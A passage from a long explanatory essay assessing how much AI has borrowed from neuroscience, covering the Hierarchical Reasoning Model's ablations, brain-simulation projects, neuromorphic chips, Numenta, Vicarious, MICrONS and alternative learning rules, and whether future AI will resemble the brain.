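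The transformer also differs from neural circuits in how it handles memory and time. A person holds the beginning of a sentence in mind through continuing brain activity. A transformer has no such working memory, and Buonomano describes it as moving that memory outside the network, into an input that grows with every word. The brain represents the order of events partly through how its activity changes over time, while a transformer attaches position information to each token. He compares the transformer to a universe in which past and present exist together, whereas a recurrent network has access only to the present input and its own state.

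These differences helped engineers. In a recurrent network, the error signal has to travel back through every step between a mistake and its cause, and it tends to fade or grow out of control on the way. Attention connects any two positions directly, which gives the signal a much shorter path. A transformer also applies the same weights at every position. This is another form of weight sharing, and it is open to the same biological objection that *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* raises against image networks that apply one layer to every patch of a picture.

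Engineers have twice gained a lot by assuming that a network can use exact copies of its weights in many places. A computer can do this easily, but the brain has no obvious way to.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The causes of an advance from decades ago are hard to test. A recent case provides better evidence because several teams removed or replaced the brain-inspired parts of one system and measured what happened.

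Wang, Li and colleagues, most of them at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, introduced a small network called the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in a 2025 paper of the same name. They argued that the brain reasons well because slow, higher areas of the cortex guide faster, lower ones, and pointed to the difference between slow theta waves (4 to 8 cycles a second) and fast gamma waves (30 to 100). HRM accordingly has a slow module meant for abstract planning and a fast one meant for detailed calculation. Each is a small transformer. In the version they tested, the fast module updates its state twice, then the slow module updates once, and the model runs this cycle twice before answering.

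An outer loop feeds the model's internal state back into both modules for another round, up to 16 times, so the model can keep improving its answer. During training, the model gets a correction after every round.

The main test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 40.3% for HRM, which had only 27 million weights and was trained on only about 1,000 tasks. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. They also reported that HRM did more than twice as well as an ordinary transformer trained in the same way. But HRM had both the hierarchy and a learned mechanism for deciding when to stop, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

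ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested the model itself. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on hidden puzzles, which ARC Prize's researchers considered impressive for such a small model. They next ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace part of a system to find out what it contributes. When they replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else, the score came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's. They hadn't tuned the transformer, and HRM used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

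The outer loop made far more difference. Training with one extra round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds gained more than 15 points even when it was limited to one round in the test.

ARC Prize's researchers also trained HRM on just the example pairs from the 400 tasks in the test set, without the other 560 tasks Wang and colleagues used. It still reached 31%, compared with 41% in ARC Prize's version of the original result. Most of its performance therefore came from fitting those particular puzzles rather than from reasoning skills learned on other tasks.

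*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) compares ARC Prize's two main findings. On this benchmark, the hierarchy that gave the model its name raised accuracy by about 3 points, from 35.7% to 39.0%, while the outer loop of repeated refinement with correction raised it by about 20 points, from 19% to 39%.

Wang and colleagues also justified HRM's outer loop with neuroscience, but their biological explanation seems to have been too vague to guide the design. They wrote that rhythms in the brain regulate when learning takes place, and they compared the stopping mechanism to fast and slow thinking. Knowing that brain rhythms affect learning wouldn't lead an engineer to improve an answer 16 times and correct it after each attempt. ARC Prize also points out that an earlier design, the Universal Transformer, already had both a refinement loop and a similar way to decide when to stop.

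Jolicoeur-Martineau then built a simpler model that wasn't based on biology. It uses one network of 7 million weights in place of HRM's two modules, and treats their two internal states as a draft answer and a set of working notes. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Jolicoeur-Martineau also dropped a training shortcut that sends the error back through only the last two steps. HRM's developers had defended the shortcut partly because it seemed more plausible for a brain. When Jolicoeur-Martineau put it back, accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles fell from 87.4% to 56.5%.

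HRM came to resemble the brain in one respect. After training, activity in its slow module varied along about three times as many independent dimensions as activity in its fast one. Wang and colleagues compared this with a ratio of about 2.25 between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex, but acknowledged that the evidence was only correlational. Because the hierarchy added little on ARC-AGI, the resemblance does very little to explain why the model worked.

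The labels "planner" and "worker" may not fit either. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) replaced, froze or erased each module's state at different moments. On Sudoku, they found the developing solution mainly in the slow module. On mazes, the fast module carried most of the intermediate route, and the slow one mattered mainly for the final output. In their tests, a recurrent transformer with only one state solved slightly more of the Sudoku puzzles than HRM did.

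However, it would be a mistake to conclude that different speeds are useless. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, combined the two states into one and made its channels change at different rates. Each channel follows this rule:

new state = (1 − *a*) × old state + *a* × latest output

The fastest channel has *a* = 1, so it contains only the latest output. The slowest has *a* = 1/49, so it still reflects what the network computed dozens of steps earlier. The model reads its answer from the slower half of the channels. On ARC-AGI-1, the model beat Jolicoeur-Martineau's published result by 5.4 points. When Glass and colleagues trained a model with a single state and no such averaging, it solved more than 99% of its training Sudokus but only 52 to 57% of new ones. They think slow channels prevent overfitting because an intermediate result has to persist for many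 steps before it affects the answer.

The original intuition may be partly right, in that combining fast and slow processes helps, even though separate modules seem unnecessary for these puzzles. But engineers had built recurrent networks with several timescales long before HRM, and they can explain the benefit without mentioning the cortex.

HRM's developers have since produced some evidence in favour of the full hierarchy. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a billion-weight HRM language model with other designs that used about the same amount of training computation. On DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, an ordinary transformer scored 75.3, a transformer that repeats its layers in a loop scored 76.2, and HRM scored 82.2.

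In the same experiments, changes to training helped more than the architecture did. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changing what an ordinary transformer learned to predict and which words it could see raised its score from 40.6 to 53.2. Replacing the transformer with HRM then raised the score to 60.7. The team also developed new methods to keep HRM stable during training, so it is hard to know how much of the second gain came from having fast and slow modules. These results justify further tests of the hierarchy on language, where it may matter more than it does on grid puzzles. For now, independent evidence supports a much smaller contribution from the hierarchy than the original announcement claimed.

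### Verdicts on the main cases

The table counts only the study of brains as neuroscience, and notes where psychology deserves the credit instead.

| Idea | Did the neuroscience come first? | Was it specific enough? | Did the borrowed feature cause the advance? | Is it still in use? | Credit to neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted connections that learn | Yes | Yes | Very probably | Yes | High |
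| Backpropagation | No | No | Engineers borrowed nothing | Yes | None |
| Local, layered image filters | Yes | Yes | Yes, together with shared weights | Yes | High |
| Shared filter weights | Partly | No, the recordings contradicted it | Yes, but mostly as an engineering idea | Yes | Low |
| Temporal-difference learning | No, though psychology did | Psychology was, in part | Yes | Yes | Very low |
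| Experience replay | The theory did, but not the best-known recordings | No | Yes, in the Atari system | Yes | Some |
| Dropout | Yes | No | Randomness helped, but its link to the brain is doubtful | Yes, but less than before | Low |
| Attention in transformers | Yes | No | Only the general idea | Yes | Low |
| HRM's fast and slow modules | Yes | Partly | Barely on ARC-AGI, perhaps more on language | In research models | Low so far |

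## Brain-copying programs that fell short of their aims

Convolutional networks borrowed one arrangement of cells from the brain. Other programs have tried to copy much more of it, including its individual neurons, electrical signals and learning rule. None has yet produced a leading AI system, but several never tried to, so it is fairer to judge each one by its founders' aims.

### Simulating the brain cell by cell

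In 2005 the neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. He wanted to rebuild a piece of rat cortex on an IBM supercomputer, neuron by neuron, and then work up to larger brains. In 2009 he told a TED audience that a simulation of the whole human brain was possible within ten years. According to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong—and How to Fix It*, he also promised to send a hologram to talk to the audience. In January 2013 the European Union picked his plan for a Human Brain Project as one of two "flagships", each due to receive about €1 billion over ten years.

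The project was mainly about neuroscience and medicine, but it also had aims for AI. In his 2012 Scientific American article *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, Markram wrote that the brain's wiring plan would inspire "brainlike computers and intelligent robots". The final test would be to give the simulated brain a simulated body, teach it skills and judge whether it was truly intelligent.

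Nobody could measure the brain's 100 trillion or so synapses, so Markram planned to find the rules that determine which types of neuron connect and have software fill in the wiring. His team tried this first on a column of newborn rat cortex with a few tens of thousands of cells. In 2008 they gave the model a simulated electrical pulse, and activity spread between its layers and oscillated as it does in slices of living tissue. In *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015), Markram, Muller and colleagues reported that a later version reproduced the results of experiments on real brains without any tuning of its parameters.

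Critics doubted that such a model would explain anything. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, pointed out that the project had no detailed map of the brain's connections to guide its simulations and no biological hypotheses to test. Supporters replied that biologists had doubted the Human Genome Project too. But that project had a well-defined goal, reading out a sequence, so everyone could tell when it was finished.

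Nobody had a comparable test for a simulated brain. When a rival IBM team led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, Markram accused the team of fakery. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, argues that this cast doubt on brain simulation as a whole, since anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and call the result brain-like.

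The dispute reached a crisis in 2014, when Markram and his two fellow directors cut cognitive neuroscience from the core programme and 18 laboratories left. More than 800 scientists eventually signed a letter of protest. A mediation committee of 27 scientists agreed with the critics on almost every point, though two members dissented. In February 2015 the project's board disbanded the three-person executive committee.

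Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after receiving €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. It had not simulated a whole human brain, but it had produced a widely used atlas of about 200 brain regions, personalised brain models that surgeons are testing in a French epilepsy trial, and EBRAINS, a shared platform for data and simulation. It also supported NEST, a program for simulating spiking networks, which EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite* says is now part of a standard test of computer processors. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* recounts that an expert panel appointed by the European Commission gave the project a strongly positive ten-year assessment. That verdict is reasonable for the infrastructure project it became, but does not apply to the project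 Markram had promised.

Blue Brain continued separately until the end of 2024. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, Markram puts its cost to the Swiss government at 330 million francs. Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defines success as being able to reconstruct model mouse brains semi-automatically, with simplified models for the least understood areas. By that standard the project largely succeeded, and it released its software and data. But one of its late results supports the critics. The project built a model of rat cortex with 4.2 million detailed neurons, and according to the journal eLife's assessment of *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, the findings were solid but "could have likely been obtained using a much smaller portion of the model".

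Computing power is becoming less of an obstacle. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) estimate that the European supercomputer JUPITER could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly as many as in the human cortex. The largest network they ran had about 230 million neurons, wired at random. Their realistic model of 32 areas of macaque cortex had only 4.1 million neurons, and each second of its activity took about 15 seconds to simulate.

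Researchers have made the most progress on animals whose wiring they can measure. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), models based on the full wiring map of the adult fruit fly have successfully predicted how its feeding and grooming circuits work, but meaningful progress on whole brains is still limited to small organisms. Mineault blames the Human Brain Project's failure partly on its purely computational approach, since the tools to measure many of the details it set out to simulate did not exist.

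The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that a new Stanford project will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain recordings from roughly 100 people. The model, which is not built from neurons, may predict brain activity well, but the project uses AI to study the brain and does not try to create AI by copying a brain.

### How a spiking chip computes

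Neuromorphic engineers copy the way neurons signal and leave out most of their biology. In a typical spiking chip, each artificial neuron keeps a running total, usually called its voltage, which leaks away over time:

new voltage = leak × old voltage + weights of the inputs that have just spiked

If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets to zero. Suppose the leak is 0.9, the threshold is 1, and two inputs each have a weight of 0.6. A spike from the first input raises the voltage to 0.6, and one step later it has fallen to 0.54. If the second input spikes on the next step, the voltage reaches 0.9 × 0.54 + 0.6, or about 1.09, and the neuron fires. If the second spike instead comes ten steps after the first, the voltage reaches only 0.81 and the neuron doesn't fire, so the timing of spikes carries information.

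A spiking chip saves energy by working only when signals arrive and by keeping memory beside computation. It also needs simpler arithmetic. Because a spike is either present or absent, the chip can add weights without multiplying them.

The savings depend on how many spikes a task needs. An ordinary artificial neuron with 1,000 inputs does 1,000 multiplications and additions for each answer. If 2% of a spiking neuron's inputs are active at each step, it does 20 additions per step. An answer that takes 10 steps then requires 200 additions, but one that takes 50 steps requires 1,000, which removes most of the advantage. GPUs also benefit when many people use the same model, because they can fetch a weight from memory once and apply it to many users' inputs.

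### TrueNorth, Loihi and SpiNNaker

The best-known spiking machines differ a lot in size and purpose. The figures below come from their developers, and the machines' neurons are much simpler than biological ones.

| System | Neurons | Power | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM TrueNorth, one chip (2014) | 1 million | About 0.07 watts | Recognising people and vehicles in video |
| SpiNNaker, a million processor cores (2018) | Up to 1 billion by design | Up to about 100 kilowatts | Simulating brain circuits, controlling robots |
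| Intel Hala Point, 1,152 Loihi 2 chips (2024) | 1.15 billion | Up to 2.6 kilowatts | Research on optimisation and scientific computing |

IBM developed the TrueNorth chip with about $53 million from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Quartz reported that the company hoped to build a system with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that ran on one kilowatt. Ten thousand TrueNorth chips would have had that many neurons and used about 700 watts. But each chip had 256 million synapses, so together they would have had only about 2.6 trillion, roughly a fortieth of the target. The largest machine IBM announced, for the US Air Force, had 64 million neurons.

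TrueNorth could handle small tasks. In 2016 Steven Esser and colleagues at IBM trained convolutional networks by backpropagation on ordinary computers and then transferred the weights to the chip. The networks came close to the best accuracy of the time on several image and speech datasets, while using between 25 and 275 milliwatts.

IBM's next chip, NorthPole, is a fairly direct test of which brain-like feature was useful. Modha's team kept the memory beside the computation but dropped the spikes, so NorthPole runs ordinary neural networks with low-precision arithmetic. In 2024 IBM reported that 16 NorthPole cards, using 672 watts, ran a language model with 3 billion weights at about 28,000 tokens a second. This was much more energy-efficient than the fastest-responding GPU in the comparison. Memory placement seems to have provided most of what IBM wanted from the brain, and engineers could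 use it without changing how they trained their models.

Intel was more willing to change the algorithms. Its first Loihi chip, from 2018, had about 131,000 neurons and could adjust its own synapses while running. In a 2021 survey, Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel wrote that ordinary feedforward networks gained little or nothing from Loihi, but that networks using feedback, sparse activity and precise spike timing did some computations with orders of magnitude less time and energy. These included certain search and optimisation problems, which are useful but are not the main reason companies buy AI chips. In 2025 Bradley Theilman and Brad Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories showed that Loihi 2 could solve the equations engineers use to calculate stress in materials, which is a real achievement for the hardware but has little to do with AI.

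SpiNNaker, built at the University of Manchester for about £15 million, uses ordinary processor cores to simulate spiking neurons in software. Its designers wanted to model brain circuits in real time, so it should be judged mainly as a scientific instrument. Even for that purpose, conventional hardware was a strong competitor. In 2018 Sacha van Albada and colleagues ran a model of about 77,000 cortical neurons on both SpiNNaker and a conventional computer cluster using NEST. At its most efficient setting, the cluster used about as much energy per synaptic event as SpiNNaker did. The same year, James Knight and Thomas Nowotny found that GPUs could simulate a cortical model faster than either SpiNNaker or the cluster, and with less energy. The Manchester group later got the model running in real time on SpiNNaker.

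SpiNNaker2, the successor to SpiNNaker, is the Human Brain Project's clearest contribution to AI hardware. According to Helmholtz's *Human Brain Project celebrates successful completion* (2023), the University of Manchester and TU Dresden developed it within the project, and the company SpiNNcloud Systems is selling it for AI. In 2025, Sandia National Laboratories installed a SpiNNaker2 machine that can simulate roughly 175 million neurons.

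### Training, software and spiking language models

Backpropagation relies on slopes, and the output of an all-or-nothing neuron has no useful slope. Engineers have two main ways around this. One is to train an ordinary network and then convert it, using the number of spikes in a given period to represent each neuron's output. Representing precise values then takes many time steps, which uses up the energy savings. The other is to use a surrogate gradient, in which the neuron still spikes when the network runs, but the training program calculates slopes as if the output changed smoothly. This works much better, but it takes a lot of memory because the program has to track every neuron through every time step.

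Software made the problem worse, because IBM had to create a new programming language for TrueNorth, while anyone with a GPU could use free tools that thousands of people had tested. Researchers who wanted to try a spiking network therefore usually simulated it on a GPU, which gains little efficiency from sparse spikes because it is designed for dense arithmetic.

In 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, a spiking language model with versions of 7 billion and 76 billion weights. Both are far larger than earlier spiking language models such as SpikeGPT, which had 216 million weights in 2023. The researchers reported that the smaller version began answering a 4-million-token input more than 100 times faster than a standard transformer, and that its spiking scheme left about 69% of its activity at zero.

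However, spiking accounts for little of the speed. SpikingBrain's developers started with the weights of an existing transformer, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and replaced much of its attention with versions that need less computation because they either cover a limited window of text or compress earlier text into a fixed-size state. Neither change requires spikes. The team also ran the model on GPUs, so its energy savings from spiking are estimates of what a suitable chip might achieve.

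In a smaller experiment on actual hardware, Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a 370-million-weight language model to the Loihi 2 chip in 2025. They reported that it ran up to three times as fast as transformer models on a small GPU and used half the energy. Their model avoids the large matrix multiplications of a transformer, so the comparison changed the model as well as the chip. Results like this make neuromorphic chips plausible for phones and robots, but they are much weaker evidence that spiking will be part of the largest AI systems. The full workshop report *NeuroAI and Beyond* still lists "Do binary spikes still make sense in NeuroAI?" as an open question.

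### Theories of the cortex turned into products

Jeff Hawkins, known for the PalmPilot handheld computer, co-founded Numenta in 2005 to build machines based on the principles of the cortex. Like Byrnes, he thought that the cortex runs one general algorithm. Numenta's version of this algorithm was hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), which learns to predict sequences.

In a typical HTM network, each input activates about 40 of 2,048 columns, and each column contains 32 cells. The columns represent the current item, and the choice of cells within them represents what came before it. If the network learns the sequences A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y, the letter C activates the same columns in both but different cells, so the network can predict D in the first case and Y in the second. When an unpredicted input arrives, every cell in its columns fires, which signals a surprise. Each connection changes according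 to local activity, so the network can keep learning while it runs.

Numenta's hierarchical temporal memory (HTM) was useful for finding anomalies in streams of data, such as sensor readings from a failing machine. In 2016 Numenta's researchers found that HTM predicted demand for New York taxis about as well as the LSTM, then the leading recurrent network, and adapted quickly when the pattern changed. HTM also scored highest on an anomaly-detection benchmark that Numenta had created. But it had no effective way to train many layers together for a difficult task, and despite its name, most applications used only one level. It was never competitive with deep learning on images or language. By 2023 Numenta was selling software that ran ordinary language models more efficiently on standard processors and kept only the original theory's emphasis on sparse activity.

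Hawkins has since proposed the Thousand Brains theory, in which every cortical column learns complete models of objects and the columns vote on what they are sensing. Each column records features at locations on the object, as a person might recognise a cup by moving a finger over it. Numenta started the Thousand Brains Project in 2024 with at least $2.7 million from the Gates Foundation, and the project later became an independent non-profit.

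The project's first system, Monty, learns by moving a sensor over objects. In 2025 Niels Leadholm and colleagues tested it on 77 simulated household objects and found that it could learn new ones without forgetting the old, using far less computation than a vision transformer. This is encouraging for continual learning, but the test was very different from ordinary vision, because Monty works out locations from depth measurements and its own known movements, and the objects mostly appeared alone. As of 2026 the project is small, and Monty has not been tested on larger problems.

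Vicarious started with more money and attention. Dileep George, another of Numenta's founders, left to start the company with Scott Phoenix in 2010, and its investors included Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos. It aimed to build general AI using ideas from research on the visual cortex.

Its main result was the recursive cortical network, which George and colleagues published in 2017. The network represents a letter's outline separately from its surface, and sideways connections keep neighbouring pieces of the outline consistent. It recognises an image by finding the arrangement of letters that best explains it. It can therefore separate overlapping letters, which is useful for solving CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites used to keep out automated programs. The network solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs and about 57% of Yahoo's and PayPal's. Security researchers generally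 consider a CAPTCHA broken if a program can solve 1%.

Google's own researchers had already done better on CAPTCHAs with a convolutional network, but they had trained it on millions of labelled examples, whereas Vicarious used a few clean examples of each character. Vicarious's network also still worked when the company spaced the letters further apart, while 25% more spacing cut the accuracy of a convolutional network trained on 2.3 million CAPTCHAs from about 90% to 7%.

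The brain-inspired structure therefore helped measurably. But its built-in assumptions about outlines and surfaces suit letters much better than cluttered photographs. Deep networks became less brittle with more data, and nobody showed that the recursive cortical network could improve in the same way. Vicarious turned to warehouse robots. In 2022 Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought the business for about $100 million, less than Vicarious had raised from investors, while George and part of the research team joined DeepMind.

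### A brain map meant to improve machine learning

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, launched MICrONS in 2016 to "revolutionize machine learning" by reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain. It planned for the resulting software to approach human performance on tasks such as learning from a single example. The programme cost about $100 million.

Researchers in the MICrONS program recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos. They then cut a cubic millimetre of that tissue into more than 25,000 slices, photographed the slices with electron microscopes and used AI to trace the wiring. The map they published in Nature in April 2025 contains more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. The program was a success as neuroscience. One of the accompanying studies found that neurons with similar responses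 tend to connect to each other, even across different areas or layers.

The benefits for machine learning were much smaller. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues, some of them MICrONS researchers, trained image classifiers to represent pictures a little more like mouse neurons do, which made the classifiers more resistant to noise and to deliberately misleading changes in the images. Engineers have not widely adopted the method. MICrONS set out to use the brain to improve AI, but so far AI has mostly helped researchers study the brain. The mapping depended heavily on deep learning, and another of the 2025 papers used a large neural network to predict how the mouse's neurons would respond to new videos.

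### Learning rules meant to replace backpropagation

Many researchers who study alternatives to backpropagation want to explain how the brain learns, so they can consider a learning rule successful even if it isn't useful to engineers. Others hope for a rule that would train networks more efficiently or suit neuromorphic chips. Feedback alignment, developed by Lillicrap and colleagues, interests both groups.

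A feedback weight with the wrong sign pushes a neuron in the wrong direction, so random feedback seems like it should fail half the time. A small example shows how the forward weight adapts.

Take a chain with one hidden neuron. The input is 1, the target output is 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. The first weight starts at 0 and the second at −0.1, while the random feedback weight is 0.5, so the feedback has the wrong sign. The rules are:

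change in first weight = 0.5 × feedback weight × error × input

change in second weight = 0.5 × error × hidden activity

On the first update the error is 1, and the first weight rises to 0.25. The hidden neuron is now active, so on the second update the second weight rises from −0.1 to about 0.03. This gives it the same sign as the feedback weight, so from then on the feedback changes the first weight in the direction that reduces the error. After four updates the output has reached about 0.55. In a large network the forward and feedback weights agree only roughly, and the resulting errors accumulate over many layers.

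In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested two brain-inspired alternatives to backpropagation, feedback alignment and target propagation, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They used networks without shared weights, to stay closer to the brain. Backpropagation misclassified 71.4% of the test images, which is poor by the standards of ordinary convolutional networks. Feedback alignment misclassified 93.1%. Versions of target propagation, which gives each layer a desired activity, misclassified at least 98%, close to the 99.9% expected from guessing.

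A year later Mohamed Akrout and colleagues largely removed that gap. One of their methods, which John Kolen and Jordan Pollack had first proposed in 1994, lets the feedback weights learn too. Every forward weight and its feedback partner receive the same change, and both also shrink slightly at each step. The identical changes cancel when one weight is subtracted from the other, so the difference between them only shrinks:

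new difference = (1 − shrinkage) × old difference

With a shrinkage of 0.005 per step, less than 1% of the original difference remains after 1,000 steps. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network trained this way came within about a percentage point of backpropagation. This was an advance for neuroscience because it showed that the brain would not need to copy weights from one connection to another. The method appeals less to engineers because it works by becoming nearly identical to backpropagation, which ordinary chips can already do exactly.

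More distinctive learning rules have had less success. Geoffrey Hinton's 2022 forward-forward algorithm trains each layer to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data, with no backward pass. Hinton reported that it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and generalised slightly less well on several small problems. In predictive coding, neurons settle into activity that reduces local prediction errors before the weights change. In 2025, Francesco Innocenti and colleagues used it to train networks of up to 128 layers, a depth at which earlier versions had failed, but on simple image tasks. None of these rules has trained a language model that competes with the leading ones.

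### Why these programs fell short

The large neuroscience projects were hurt most by the lack of a theory of which details of the brain mattered for intelligence. The Human Brain Project, Blue Brain and MICrONS all gathered or simulated a huge amount of detail without one. The Human Brain Project's problems are usually blamed on poor management, and the mediators did find serious conflicts of interest. But Blue Brain, which had the same founder and method, ran for almost twenty years without a comparable revolt and didn't give engineers a design for AI either. MICrONS was well run and met its mapping goal, but it had the same gap in theory.

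Some brain-copying programs chose the wrong level of detail. Blue Brain modeled the shapes of individual neurons, but its reviewers thought a much smaller model would have been enough. TrueNorth copied the spikes that neurons use to signal, and IBM got better AI results when it removed them. The recursive cortical network copied a more abstract feature, the separation of outlines from surfaces, and had a measurable advantage on tasks that suited it. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that engineers should copy the brain at the level where they can explain what a feature is for.

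The strongest defense of spiking networks is that the hardware was unsuitable. Researchers mostly had to test them on GPUs, which don't exploit their main advantage, while the chips designed for them lacked good training methods and software. This defense is weaker for learning rules such as feedback alignment, which run well on GPUs but still did worse than backpropagation on hard tasks unless they closely approximated it.

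Small budgets held back Numenta, and probably the alternative learning rules too, since nobody has spent nearly as much on them as companies spend on transformers. But the Human Brain Project had €607 million, and the original transformer showed promise with little money. Its larger version beat the best existing translation systems after training for three and a half days on eight GPUs. Investors spent billions on transformers only after results like that. HTM and the spiking chips did not produce a similar result on a task that many people cared about, despite having years to do so.

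Several programs also changed their goals. The Human Brain Project moved to shared infrastructure, IBM to chips without spikes, Numenta to efficient software and Vicarious to robots. In most of these cases the change followed the technical trouble, so it was more a result of that trouble than a cause. Because the goals changed, the founders' original ideas rarely got a full test, which limits how much the programs' failure can prove.

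## Whether little borrowing in the past means future AI will be unlike the brain

Engineers have rarely gained much by copying the brain, so it is tempting to conclude that future AI won't resemble one. That argument has three premises:

1. Neuroscience has seldom supplied AI's decisive ideas.
2. The past rate of borrowing predicts the future rate.
3. Without borrowing, AI will not come to resemble the brain.

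The conclusion that future AI will be unlike the brain depends on three claims. The first is that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience, the second is that it will continue to borrow little, and the third is that it won't come to resemble the brain without borrowing. History supports the first claim fairly well and gives some guidance about the second. The third is the argument's main weakness, because AI could come to resemble the brain without any borrowing.

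### How often neuroscience supplied the decisive idea

AI has seldom borrowed from neuroscience, but two of its most important ideas came from the study of brains: networks that learn by adjusting weighted connections, and the local, layered filters of convolutional networks. Engineers got most of the others, including backpropagation and the calculation inside attention, from elsewhere.

Every large language model is built from weighted connections, so one could reasonably argue that this one idea from neuroscience deserves more credit than everything engineers have added since. That matters less for a forecast, because engineers already have weighted connections and the question is where they will get their next idea. The two major ideas borrowed from neuroscience both go back to brain research from before 1970. Nothing engineers have taken from the field since then has mattered as much,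 so the recent record is worse than the overall one.

### Whether the past rate predicts the future

One reason for doubt is that brain science is unfinished. Even Gershman, who is sceptical about past borrowing, notes that models based on Hubel and Wiesel's findings explain surprisingly little of the activity in the visual cortex, and that newer models of early visual areas do only slightly better than untrained ones. He allows that the visual system's complexity may hold untapped computational potential. If so, borrowing from the brain may have failed so far because it was tried too early, and it could work once neuroscientists know more.

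Earlier researchers also lacked computing power. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match a human brain. At that rate, twenty years of learning, or about 6 × 10⁸ seconds, would take roughly 6 × 10²³ operations. Training GPT-3, released the same year, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. On these figures, nobody before 2020 could have given a brain-like learner as much computation as a human brain performs by adulthood.

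But limited computing power doesn't explain why AI hasn't matched smaller brains. A mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons as a person and matures in about two months. If computation scales with the number of neurons, training an artificial mouse to maturity would take around 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or a few weeks on a single research GPU from 2014. Nobody built a system that learns like a mouse then, and nobody has since, so researchers were probably short of theory as well as computing power.

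The available chips may have favoured some ideas over others. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker argues that such lotteries can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures.

Neural networks are themselves an example, since someone who judged them on their record in 1995 would have rated them far too low. In 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats in video frames. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues trained networks of similar size on three computers fitted with GPUs, chips developed largely for video games.

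Spiking networks may have had the same bad luck. However, the hardware lottery helps explain why old ideas failed more than it gives a reason to expect them to succeed. As long as companies keep buying GPUs, ideas that suit GPUs will keep succeeding, and the past will remain a good guide. The lottery matters for a forecast only if the hardware changes or if the idea never needed special hardware. For instance, a new set of training signals could be used on the chips that companies already own.

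There are also very few major advances to count. Scott Alexander's list has only three since the first neural networks. Suppose neuroscience guided none of them. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, gives the chance that it will guide the next one:

chance = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2) = 1/5

If we count the modern deep learning of 2010 as a success because its best-known early results used convolutional networks, the chance doubles to 2/5. The record is too short to give a precise rate, since reclassifying one case changes the answer so much.

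The best reply is that the evidence includes more than three advances. Engineers have also made hundreds of smaller improvements to how they train networks, and few of those came from neuroscience either. Projects such as Numenta and the Human Brain Project did not give engineers a competitive design. Such failures are stronger evidence when a project had enough time and money to succeed, as some of these did. Neuroscience probably won't guide the next major advance, though there still seems to be a substantial chance that it will.

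### Why AI might resemble the brain anyway

Octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved eyes with a lens and a retina because both faced the problem of forming an image. Engineers working on the same problems as the brain could likewise arrive at its methods independently. LeCun's proposal for a learner with fixed drives may be an example, since it came mainly from engineering.

The contravariance principle is the idea that harder tasks produce more convergence. Many kinds of system can tell light from dark, but far fewer can recognise a friend in a crowd, so two systems that both manage it are more likely to work alike. The philosopher Chandra Sripada applies similar reasoning to language, suggesting that language models and humans may "converge on some of the same principles for intelligent cognition" (quoted in Neuroskeptic, 2026, *AI and Human Self-Understanding*).

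Convergence depends on shared constraints as well as shared tasks. The brain had to run on 20 watts, grow from a small genome and use slow, noisy cells, limits that engineers don't face. Octopus eyes have the same overall plan as ours but different wiring, with light-sensing cells that face the incoming light instead of away from it. AI could likewise share the brain's overall plan but little of its detail.

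Gershman thinks engineers should look for convergence rather than inspiration. He considers this most useful when ordinary AI benchmarks don't clearly separate existing algorithms, because similarity to the brain can then serve as another benchmark. But he warns against reducing the brain to a single number for engineers to optimise, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Researchers have nevertheless produced many such numbers, and they make up much of the evidence for convergence.

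### How researchers score a network against a brain

The usual method tests whether a network's internal activity predicts activity in a brain:

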